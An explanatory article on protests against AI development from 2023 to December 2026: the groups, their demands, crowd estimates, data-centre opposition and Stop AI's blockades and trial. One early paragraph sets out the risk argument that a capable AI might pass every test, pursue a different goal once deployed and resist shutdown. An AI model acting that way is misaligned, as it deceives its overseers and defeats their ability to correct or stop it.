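# Protests against AI development and the spread of AI-risk warnings on social media

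## The protest groups and what they demand

Protesters against AI development use demonstrations, boycotts and political campaigns to try to stop, slow or redirect the building of more powerful AI. The protests began in 2023, mostly among people who feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Illustrators, climate activists, a nurses' union and opponents of new data centres have since joined. Their demands now range from a boycott of one chatbot to a permanent worldwide ban on any AI smarter than people.

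The protests draw small crowds compared with those of other causes, and much of the movement's reach comes from amplification, meaning anything that shows a message to more people than its author could reach alone. Examples include reposts, press coverage, paid sponsorships and the software that picks which posts a user sees.

### What the protesters fear

An existential risk is a risk that something kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's future. Protesters who use the term are mostly thinking of superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. No company has built superintelligence yet. Companies more often talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*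 (2026). Some protest groups use "AGI" for any AI smarter than humans, so "AGI" and "superintelligence" often mean the same thing on their placards.

The worry about control starts with how developers build AI systems. They adjust the internal numbers of a large network until its outputs score well on an objective, rather than writing rules for its behaviour, and the objective at best approximates what people want. If a weak system learns the wrong lesson, someone notices and corrects it, but a system that plans better than its makers might pass every test, pursue a different goal once in use, and resist being shut down, because a shutdown would interfere with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends up turning everything, including people, into paperclips. The argument doesn't assume that the system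 is malicious or conscious. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, as saying that the danger comes from AI's competence: "not from how it feels, but what it does".

Researchers use the word alignment for the work of making a system's goals match its makers' intentions. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Axios reported. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. The organisers of the campaign around Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* go much further. They hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and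 they insist in *March to Stop Superintelligence* that they are not exaggerating. These are all judgements, because there are no past superintelligences from which to measure the risk.

Most of these people are asking for a pause in building more capable AI until stated conditions are met. The pause would apply to "frontier" development, the training of the most capable new systems, and would leave today's chatbots running.

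### The open letter of March 2023

The idea of a pause reached the general public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week before. The signatories included Elon Musk and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Sources usually report more than 30,000 signatures, but Struckman and Kupiec, writing within two months of the letter's publication, reported more than 50,000.

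Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 of the earliest signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause. They heard back from 37 and spoke with 21. Almost none of the 21 had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not agree with the letter's more apocalyptic passages. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Most wanted attention from developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry who works on neuroethics, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. The sample is small and leaves out everyone who refused to sign, but it shows that signing a pause letter is weak evidence that someone expects extinction.

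No lab paused. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others objected that the letter promoted a science-fiction scenario over the harm AI was already doing. Yudkowsky argued that six months was far too short and that the halt should be indefinite.

The letter collected signatures but did not create a group that people could join. Two months later, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

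### The groups

**PauseAI** wants to halt frontier AI development until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control, according to its *About Us* page. Its proposals include an international AI safety agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Maxime Fournes runs the global organisation and Meindertsma chairs its board. It lists national chapters in a dozen countries, including Kenya and Czechia, as well as a British chapter led by Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher. Its leaders know that many people think a pause is impossible. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes answer that a movement needs one clear, defensible demand, and that an organised group of people who care about catastrophic risk would help any serious safety policy. This is a reasonable case for the organisation, but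 it partly concedes that a pause may be impossible.

**PauseAI US** began as part of the same network and is now a separate organisation. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded it after the 2023 letter and still leads it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, it seeks an international treaty to pause frontier AI until representative oversight is in place and further work can be done safely. Both organisations forbid breaking the law, and Elmore says she expelled two members who wanted to do so (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

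Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded **Stop AI** in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. Its written proposal asks governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, rather than pause its development, citing mass job loss as well as extinction. Stop AI is also the only group in this section that openly embraces civil disobedience, following the model of the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, as UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes. It insists on non-violence. Police have arrested members for blocking OpenAI's doors. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025, and Goldman found five co-leaders in charge in April 2026.

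**Stop the AI Race**, which Michael Trazzi organises from San Francisco, asks for less. Its march in March 2026 had one demand, that every chief executive publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other lab does the same (Stop The AI Race, 2026). The condition matters because a lab that stops alone loses the lead to its rivals, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. The first company to make the promise gives up almost nothing, since it takes effect only when everyone has made it. According to the organisers, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said he would be open to the idea. The writer Robin Sloan says in *Stop AI march* that he would have stayed away from a march on the theme of "AI BAD" and came because this demand was simple and possible to meet.

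The local news site SFist's *A Stop the AI Race protest* (2026) notes that the organisers had not made explicit what a pause should accomplish. Their demand also lacked a means of verification. PauseAI's British chapter had made nearly the same demand in London three weeks earlier, but PauseAI UK's *PauseAI x Pull the Plug* added independent auditors, who would monitor every company and country under a treaty. By July, Trazzi's version also covered China. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for government to pace the industry, *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* announced a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause inside the city.

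**Pull the Plug** was PauseAI's partner at that London march. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. In these assemblies, a small group of ordinary people would hear expert testimony at length and then make recommendations that the government would have to carry out. According to *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, earlier movements made the same request about climate and economics and rarely made much progress.

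**QuitGPT** is a consumer boycott that asks people to delete ChatGPT, cancel their subscriptions and use something else. A pause in AI development is not its central demand. According to Geo News (2026), it started in early February 2026. Its political objections were to donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the US immigration enforcement agency's use of OpenAI's technology. QuitGPT claims more than 2.5 million participants, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this figure combines people who cancelled, people who pledged to stop and people who only shared the news, so it is a poor measure of how many left. In QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, its organisers also ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Brockman and other technology figures.

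**Irreplaceable**, a new American advocacy organisation, has the broadest programme. It demands "a say" (public control over how companies use AI), "a stake" (an economy that works for everyone) and "a slowdown" (a bar on systems that pose existential risks). Its *Our Plan* sets out a timetable that runs through the 2028 elections to binding federal rules by 1 January 2030. The group called a national walkout for 20 October 2026 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of 1982.

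**ControlAI** buys advertising and lobbies lawmakers instead of holding street protests. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI start-up run by Connor Leahy, in 2023. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls it the most professional of the activist groups. Its main success by late 2025 was getting British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on extinction risk.

The **Future of Life Institute**, which published the 2023 letter, has since hardened its position. In October 2025 it gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. The signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute released a poll of Americans at the same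 time. Its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the 5% that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which does not follow, because a person can want both regulation and a race, or have no opinion.

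The institute also matters to the rest of the movement as a funder. Goldman says it is PauseAI's largest single funder, and Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant to Elmore's organisation. The institute also funds the publisher of Transformer, a source for several of the descriptions above.

| Group | Start and base | Main demand | Methods and the law |
|---|---|---|---|
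| PauseAI | May 2023, Utrecht; national chapters | Pause frontier AI until it is provably safe and under democratic control | Lawful protest only |
| PauseAI US | After the 2023 letter; United States | Treaty to pause frontier AI | Lawful protest and lobbying only |
| Stop AI | 2024, San Francisco Bay Area | Permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI | Non-violent law-breaking accepted |
| Stop the AI Race | Marching by March 2026, San Francisco | Conditional pause by every major lab | Marches, "peaceful, nonviolent" |
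| Pull the Plug | End of 2025, Britain | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches and public meetings |
| QuitGPT | February 2026, United States | Boycott ChatGPT; refuse AI industry election money | Boycott and pledges |
| Irreplaceable | 2026, United States | Federal law by 2030; "Freeze AI Now" | Walkout, petition, election campaigning |
| ControlAI | 2023, Britain | Political recognition of extinction risk | Lobbying and advertising, no demonstrations |
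| Future of Life Institute | 2014, United States | Prohibit superintelligence until science and public agree | Open letters, polls, grants |

### Extinction, present harms and data centres

People with different complaints about AI now march together. At the London march of February 2026, Transformer spoke to Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence. He doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic, but his main concern was still Bostrom's paperclip scenario. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were copying their work and replacing them. One had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything." Other marchers talked about the water that data centres use. Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against data centres around Britain that weekend, supported the march.

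Extinction risk, present harms (lost jobs, copied art, surveillance) and local objections to data centres require different remedies. A verified worldwide pause would address extinction risk, at least while it held, but would not help an illustrator whose style existing models can already imitate. Paying artists would not slow the race to superintelligence. If a town blocks a data centre, the developer may just build it in the next county. The groups' interests do overlap, since blocking enough data centres would leave less computing power for training new models, but residents worried about their electricity bills need not care about that.

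Organisers disagree over how far to combine these causes. Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and no need to choose between present and future dangers. Irreplaceable's walkout appeal, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, combines them in a list of things people refuse to give up: "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives". The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Trazzi passed on a warning from the blogger Scott Alexander that about half the participants in the San Francisco march of July 2026 would come from "random anti-data-center-type groups".

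PauseAI is the group most wary of opposing AI in general. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* addresses the objection that a mass movement will drift, polarise or turn against all AI, and says much of PauseAI's structure was designed to prevent that. In the comments on Transformer's November 2025 guide, PauseAI supporters objected to the label "anti-AI", saying that most members consider themselves techno-optimists and that what they oppose is AGI. A musician at the London march instead wanted AI to be legal only for uses licensed as legitimate.

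## How the protests grew from 2023 to December 2026

Two people attended the first PauseAI protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. They were Alistair Stewart, who organised it, and Joseph Miller, who now runs the British chapter, as Foot reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). In November 2026 the chapter marched to Downing Street with about 1,000 people, according to press reports. San Francisco's crowds have not grown in the same way. Nearly all attendance figures for both cities are rough estimates.

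### Small protests, 2023 to 2025

By the autumn of 2023 PauseAI was coordinating protests in several places on the same day. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) publicised the international protests of 21 October and another on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was about to host the first AI Safety Summit. The group was also running a small billboard campaign in London. Summits are convenient places for small groups to protest because ministers and reporters are already there.

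Attendance stayed low for the next year and a half. In June 2025 PauseAI brought around 60 volunteers to London for its first training conference. Its protest at Google DeepMind that month drew "just a few dozen people", according to Transformer. Much of the crowd may therefore have been existing volunteers.

### The marches of 2026

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI's British chapter and Pull the Plug led a march around King's Cross in London, from OpenAI's office past those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI (2026) said more than 300 people took part and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Estimates of the crowd, discussed later in this section, range from 100 to "thousands".

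A protest in San Francisco followed on 21 March, when nearly 200 people walked from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Dada, 2026). They included academics, former employees of AI labs, and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT. The organisers, Stop the AI Race, complained that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause under certain risk conditions and that OpenAI had weakened its safety commitments while restructuring. None of the companies responded publicly.

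The same group marched again on 11 July, from OpenAI's office in Mission Bay to Anthropic's headquarters. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Robin Sloan (2026), who took part, put the crowd in the "low hundreds". If both estimates are about right, the July march was at most modestly larger than the one in March.

The next protest was a sit-in on 10 August at the Washington building that houses OpenAI's office, where police arrested 13 people. Arrests are a poor guide to attendance because they leave out supporters who stayed within the law, and a sit-in requires much more commitment than a march. Stop AI had also broken the law deliberately, in blockades that had already led to trials.

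Interest surged in September after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned publicly of human extinction. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days. On 15 September the campaign demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) connects that protest with Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk. Two days later, only about two dozen people attended a rally outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, according to Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) for the local television station KTVU.

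The "Freeze AI Now" walkout of 20 October was much more widespread. Irreplaceable, which had launched only in August, organised it. According to *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, climate activists, civil-rights leaders and leaders of national labour unions founded Irreplaceable to turn anxiety and anger about AI into federal legislation. KQED reported rallies across "50 U.S. cities and college campuses", which may mean 50 sites, some in the same city, rather than 50 cities. It found about two dozen protesters at the San Francisco site, outside OpenAI's office in the Bayview district.

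If all 50 sites had drawn as many people as that one, about 1,200 people would have joined the walkout. One site is a poor sample, and a rally on a large campus could easily have been several times bigger. Still, a long list of cities mostly shows that many places had someone willing to host a rally.

A march in several cities followed on 14 November, and on 21 November PauseAI's British chapter held the biggest single event in this series. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, an article in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, reports that close to 1,000 people, most of them young, marched from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. One marcher wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence and compared it with the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) also puts the crowd at around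 1,000 and adds that PauseAI described the rally as its largest to date. Neither article identifies who counted the crowd. The number is probably best read as the organisers' figure, because both articles may have taken it from PauseAI, in which case they don't independently confirm it.

The evidence for the march of 5 December is better, though less exact. Pull the Plug led it along the same route, from the BBC to Downing Street. Royle (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, reported from the march for Socialist Worker, a left-wing newspaper that sympathised with the protesters and had no obvious reason to understate the turnout, which its headline gave as "hundreds". Mills also gives "hundreds" and says that the police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon.

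The table covers the events for which someone gave a number.

| Date | Place | Organisers | Number | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI | 2 | Miller, one of the two, in Foot |
| June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI | "A few dozen" | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London, King's Cross | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and partners | About 300 at peak; 500 over the day | Transformer; the 500 comes from Pull the Plug |
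| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco, three AI companies | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 | Dada, in the trade press |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI to Anthropic | Stop the AI Race | "Low hundreds" | Sloan, a marcher |
| 10 August 2026 | Washington, building housing OpenAI's office | Sit-in | 13 arrests | Arrests only, no crowd estimate |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, Dreamforce | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen | Torrez, local television |
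| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | About two dozen at the San Francisco site | KQED, local public media |
| 21 November 2026 | London, BBC to Downing Street | PauseAI UK | About 1,000 | CiudadCCS and Mills; original counter unknown |
| 5 December 2026 | London, BBC to Downing Street | Pull the Plug and partners | "Hundreds" | Royle, on the spot; also Mills |

### How many people marched on 28 February?

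The London march of 28 February has more turnout estimates than any of the other protests, and the highest is at least ten times the lowest.

The lowest estimate, "a group of 100 activists" at the opening rally, comes from *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026), a mocking column in the Spectator. The column gives no date, but the King's Cross route, the speech by a lecturer in digital economy and the free meal in a church hall all match 28 February. Other witnesses said a couple of hundred, or "a few hundred" in the blogger sayyesdono's *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*. Transformer gave 300 at the peak and cited Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day. The highest estimate is in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), in which a media volunteer for the climate group described marching with "thousands of other people".

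The counts from Evans, Transformer and Pull the Plug could all be correct, because they measured different things. Evans counted people at a warm-up rally, before latecomers had arrived. Transformer's 300 is the number present when the crowd was largest. Pull the Plug's 500 includes everyone who turned up at any point, even those who came only for the discussion afterwards.

It's possible to check which totals fit with a peak of 300. Pull the Plug advertised the event for noon to 4 pm. If there were never more than 300 people present, those four hours contain at most 300 × 4 = 1,200 person-hours, and

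average stay = person-hours ÷ number of different people.

If 500 different people took part, the average stay was at most 2.4 hours, which is reasonable for a march followed by a meal and a discussion. If 2,000 did, the fewest that could be called "thousands", the average stay was at most 36 minutes, or 54 minutes if a long discussion extended the event to six hours. At 36 minutes, most people would have had to leave after a stop or two and be replaced by others, which no witness describes. "Thousands" could be right only if the peak was far above 300, which would mean that almost every other observer badly underestimated the crowd.

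Crowd counts also depend on who is included. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer describes a lawyer in his thirties who saw the march go by, joined it and talked about his job. A headcount from the pavement would have included him, but a count of registrations would not. Including stewards, reporters and curious passers-by makes little difference to a count of 100,000 but can noticeably change a count of 300.

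The volunteer also probably couldn't see much of the march, having walked near the front with the stewards in a column that filled a lane of traffic and had a sound system at the rear. "Thousands" was therefore more likely an impression than a deliberate exaggeration. The organisation does not seem to have settled on that figure. A month later, Salleh (2026), in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*, forwarded to a mailing list a text headed "XR UK" that gives the turnout as "nearly 300".

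Bias explains less here than one might expect, although organisers usually have a reason to exaggerate attendance and hostile columnists a reason to understate it. PauseAI reported "more than 300" in its press release, close to Transformer's snapshot. Transformer shares a funder with PauseAI, so its figure calls for some care. The "few hundred" reported by an independent blogger who disliked much of the event is therefore useful support.

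A turnout figure repeated in many articles can still come from a single count. CiudadCCS, for example, reported in November that more than 300 people had marched in February, but that is PauseAI's number and almost certainly came from its press release.

Probably about 300 people, give or take a hundred, were there at the busiest point, and perhaps 500 came during the day. The march was therefore several times the size of the June 2025 protest. PauseAI's claim to a record is also believable, because the rival protests were so small. But the estimates are too rough to show whether the February protest in London was larger than the July one in San Francisco, since "low hundreds" could mean almost the same number.

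### How organisers put a march together

The February march drew on several groups, each of which could call on its own supporters. One small group seldom attracts a few hundred people by itself. The groups named in Salleh's forwarded text are Pull the Plug, PauseAI UK, Mad Youth Organise, Blaksox and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies.

The two groups also made different demands on their sign-up pages. PauseAI UK's page included its demand for a conditional pause. Pull The Plug's separate form for the same event, *March Against The Machines*, included a call for citizens' assemblies but did not mention extinction or a pause. Someone who signed up through that form could therefore march without agreeing to PauseAI's demand, or even reading it. The groups' shares of the crowd are uncertain. PauseAI UK believes they were equal, while one marcher guessed that there were three Pull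 The Plug supporters for every PauseAI supporter.

Organisers can use sign-up pages to estimate turnout roughly. PauseAI UK's page showed 92 people "going" in early February, a little over three weeks before the march. The crowd was about three times that size, though many would have signed up later, through the other form, or not at all. PauseAI UK has found that people register more readily for a conference or a talk than for a protest, so it likes to hold the two close together and encourage people at one to attend the other.

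PauseAI UK promised to liaise with police and keep the march legal and non-violent, so that families would feel able to come. Pull the Plug offered free food and hot drinks at a church, where participants then discussed in small groups what they wanted from AI. The discussion gave newcomers a chance to meet the organisers and each other.

King's Cross in London suited a demand aimed at company bosses, because OpenAI, Meta and Google all have offices within walking distance of each other there, and a march could include a speech outside each in a single afternoon. Stop the AI Race used San Francisco in the same way. The London marches in November and December went to Downing Street instead. The first called for an international treaty and the second for regulation, both of which only governments can provide.

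Pull the Plug organised its 5 December march more like an established campaign. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people choose a bloc to march with (climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student) and volunteer for anything from fundraising to music. *Let People Control AI* advertised a placard-making evening three days beforehand, pay-what-you-can buses, and an assembly after the march to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI. These preparations may have drawn a more varied crowd than PauseAI's, but the reports do not suggest a larger one. PauseAI had reportedly drawn about 1,000 people on the same route two weeks earlier with the narrower demand for a pause.

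For a walkout in dozens of places, the national group can supply the date, slogan and demand, but people in each city have to find a spot and bring a crowd. In San Francisco, Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable led the rally and Max Blair of Stop the AI Race was among the speakers, so an existing local group helped a new national one hold the rally. KQED saw signs there reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers", which fit Irreplaceable's broad programme better than Stop the AI Race's single demand.

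### Steady growth or bursts

Earlier in 2026, PauseAI's British organisers estimated that attendance at their protests was doubling about every seven months. Miller told Foot in September that the chapter had grown "pretty steadily", along a curve like AI's, but that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

The London crowds could fit either steady growth or a surge, depending on how many of the February marchers came for PauseAI. At a doubling every seven months, a crowd of 300 at the end of February becomes about 700 by 21 November. The reported figure was 1,000, but a crowd estimate can easily be wrong by 300, so steady growth would explain it well enough. However, a coalition held the February march. If half of those 300 people came for PauseAI, the same growth rate would give PauseAI only about 350 in November. It would then have drawn nearly three times what the trend implied,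 and something else, perhaps the September surge, must have helped.

The earlier jump is harder to describe as steady growth. Attendance rose from a few dozen people to 300 in eight months, whereas doubling every seven months would have produced fewer than 100. The obvious explanation is that several groups pooled their supporters, so part of the increase in February came from combining existing supporters. Pooling raises attendance at once, but the same groups can't keep producing that increase indefinitely.

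Turnout in San Francisco showed no upward trend. It was nearly 200 in March, in the low hundreds in July, and about two dozen in both September and October. The drop does not necessarily mean that the movement there collapsed. The March and July marches were on Saturdays, as were the London marches of February, November and December, while the Dreamforce rally in September was on a Thursday morning and the October walkout was on a Tuesday. Most people with jobs or classes can attend a protest more easily on a Saturday than on a working day, so the difference in turnout between the July march and the September rally is weak evidence of a change in support.

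London attendance appears to have risen in two steps, first when groups joined together and again in November. San Francisco's weekend marches seem to have stayed at a few hundred people, with far fewer at weekday protests. The only evidence for the November increase in London is one weakly sourced number. The online attention in September did not necessarily cause that increase, because a march that follows a surge in sign-ups could have grown for other reasons.

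### The larger fight over data centres

Opposition to data centres is much bigger than any of these marches. By one tally, at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026 alone. No march for a pause has yet stopped or delayed the training of a frontier model.

The tally combines blocked projects, which will not be built at that site, with delayed ones, which may open only a few months late. The dollar figure is the value of the affected projects, which is much larger than the amount developers lost. Projects can also be delayed by a lack of electricity or financing, as well as by local opposition. Even if only half the projects belonged in the total, that would still be dozens in three months.

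Local campaigns have some advantages over a global pause campaign. A data centre needs a particular piece of land and usually a permit, so its opponents know which officials to press and when the decision will come. The people who would live beside it have an immediate reason to attend a meeting. A pause in frontier development addresses a danger that is not tied to any one place, and it would need several companies, and probably several governments, to act together.

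Thirty-five people came by coach from Devon to the December march in London to oppose a huge data centre and battery store that the company XLinks plans near the town of Great Torrington. One of them, a member of the local action group, told Socialist Worker that hundreds of people had been joining public meetings about it. If so, a local planning dispute was drawing crowds about as large as the national march. The Devon protesters complained about water use in a drought year, the lack of real consultation and who would benefit. XLinks says that its cooling system would reuse water and would not drain local supplies.

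Organisers of AI marches want data-centre campaigners to join them because of numbers like these. At the December rally, a speaker from the group Nijjor Manush attacked plans for a data centre at the old Truman Brewery in east London. But people who oppose data centres don't automatically support the AI marches. A pause on frontier training would not necessarily cancel the Devon project, since today's AI systems need data centres too.

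## Blockades, hunger strikes and the response to violence

According to Goldman, the two members whom Holly Elmore of PauseAI US expelled for wanting to break the law were Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who later founded Stop AI. They had met through PauseAI and bonded over the idea of direct action, UnHerd reports. PauseAI, quoted in Transformer, says they founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders refused to allow illegal protests.

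The two sides mostly agreed about the danger but disagreed about what it justified. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who joined Stop AI after meeting its founders at a pro-Palestinian protest, told KQED that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what anyone else would do if they believed that. Elmore wants "democratic change through democratic means", which includes meeting with members of Congress, and a group known for its arrests would probably get fewer meetings.

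Lawbreaking does have one advantage for a very small group such as Stop AI, whose press conferences draw about twenty people. A march of that size is barely noticeable, but the same number can block a door, bring the police and end up in court, which gives reporters something new to cover at each step.

Stop AI also confronted people who share many of its fears. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at a conference of effective altruists, whose movement has funded much of the research on AI safety, and called one of the speakers, Neil Buddy Shah, a murderer. Shah chairs the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Two months later a protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

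### The blockades and the Kaufmyn trial

According to a court notice that Stop AI posted for its supporters, Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked the road outside one OpenAI building in San Francisco on 12 September 2024, then the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. They were already facing charges over these blockades when they returned on 22 February 2025.

That day Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors and locked it, and several protesters sat down in front. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* gives the prosecution's account. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and officers cut the chain. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade can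 hardly have delayed OpenAI's work.

The defendants did not deny blocking the doors. They told KQED that they were taking misdemeanour charges to trial to draw attention to their cause. In November 2025, before the trial began, a member of the defence team walked on stage in a San Francisco theatre, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and served Altman with a subpoena to testify. The stunt made national news and became the best-known moment of the case. Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* reported that Altman now had to appear as a witness, but the court quashed the subpoena in December.

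Stop AI wanted Altman's testimony for a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Under California's standard jury instruction, defendants must prove that they acted in an emergency, that they had no adequate legal alternative, that they did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided, and that a reasonable person would also have thought the act necessary.

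Stop AI had a strong case that its actions were proportionate, since chaining a door is trivial compared with extinction. Its case that the protesters had no alternative was much weaker, because the police had offered them another spot a few feet away. A juror could also accept that the risk of extinction was high and still doubt that locking an empty office would reduce it.

Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. The group had promised the first trial in which "a jury of normal people" would be asked about the extinction threat. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes a press conference on the steps of City Hall an hour before her first appearance. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came in response to the group's press release. Kaufmyn blamed the low turnout partly on short notice, as she had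 learned the date only the previous Thursday.

The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness, but in June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Either the judge did not let the jurors consider the necessity defence, or they rejected it.

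Jurors could have believed everything Russell told them about AI and still found that Kaufmyn had trespassed, so both sides probably read too much into the verdict. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called it a "resounding message" against protesters who endanger public safety, and Kaufmyn said it made her "disappointed in humans".

The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, which meant seven days in custody from 14 August with credit for each day served, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to challenge the stay-away order and said the judge had dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of free-speech problems.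 *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Democracy Now!'s interview with Kaufmyn in jail, still listed that count, but Mishaan's account is more specific, so three convictions probably remain.

By local standards the sentence was light. That same August, protesters who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024 over the war in Gaza each got 30 days in jail, half of which they could serve on a work programme, as KALW's *Pro-Palestine protestors get jail time for 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration* (2026) reports. But their convictions included false imprisonment, and closing a major bridge affects far more people than closing one office at a weekend. This single comparison gives no sign that the court treated AI protesters more harshly than others.

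Democracy Now! introduced Kaufmyn as believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI, but this is true only if "jailed" means serving a sentence after a trial. Reichstadter had already been held in the same county's jail after police arrested him outside OpenAI on 4 December 2025 for allegedly violating a stay-away order. He was still being held without bond the next day.

Neither of Kaufmyn's co-defendants had stood trial in San Francisco by the time she was sentenced. Reichstadter was awaiting trial in February 2026 and was free to speak at her press conference. Kirchner missed a hearing on 21 November 2025, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He was still missing in July 2026.

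The stay-away order may affect Stop AI more than the week in jail did, because it keeps one of the group's main organisers away from the company Stop AI has protested against most. Kaufmyn said the group was already turning its attention to City Hall, where she hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, the president of the board of supervisors and an old acquaintance.

### The hunger strikes of 2025

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the risk of extinction and call for an end to AI development. Amodei never replied. Reichstadter took vitamins and electrolytes during the strike and ended it after 30 days when, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down". He had also fasted for two weeks in 2022 to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County on climate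 change.

UnHerd reports that Reichstadter left Stop AI in August, just before the strike, so the strike was probably his own project rather than the group's. But Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with Stop AI in 2026.

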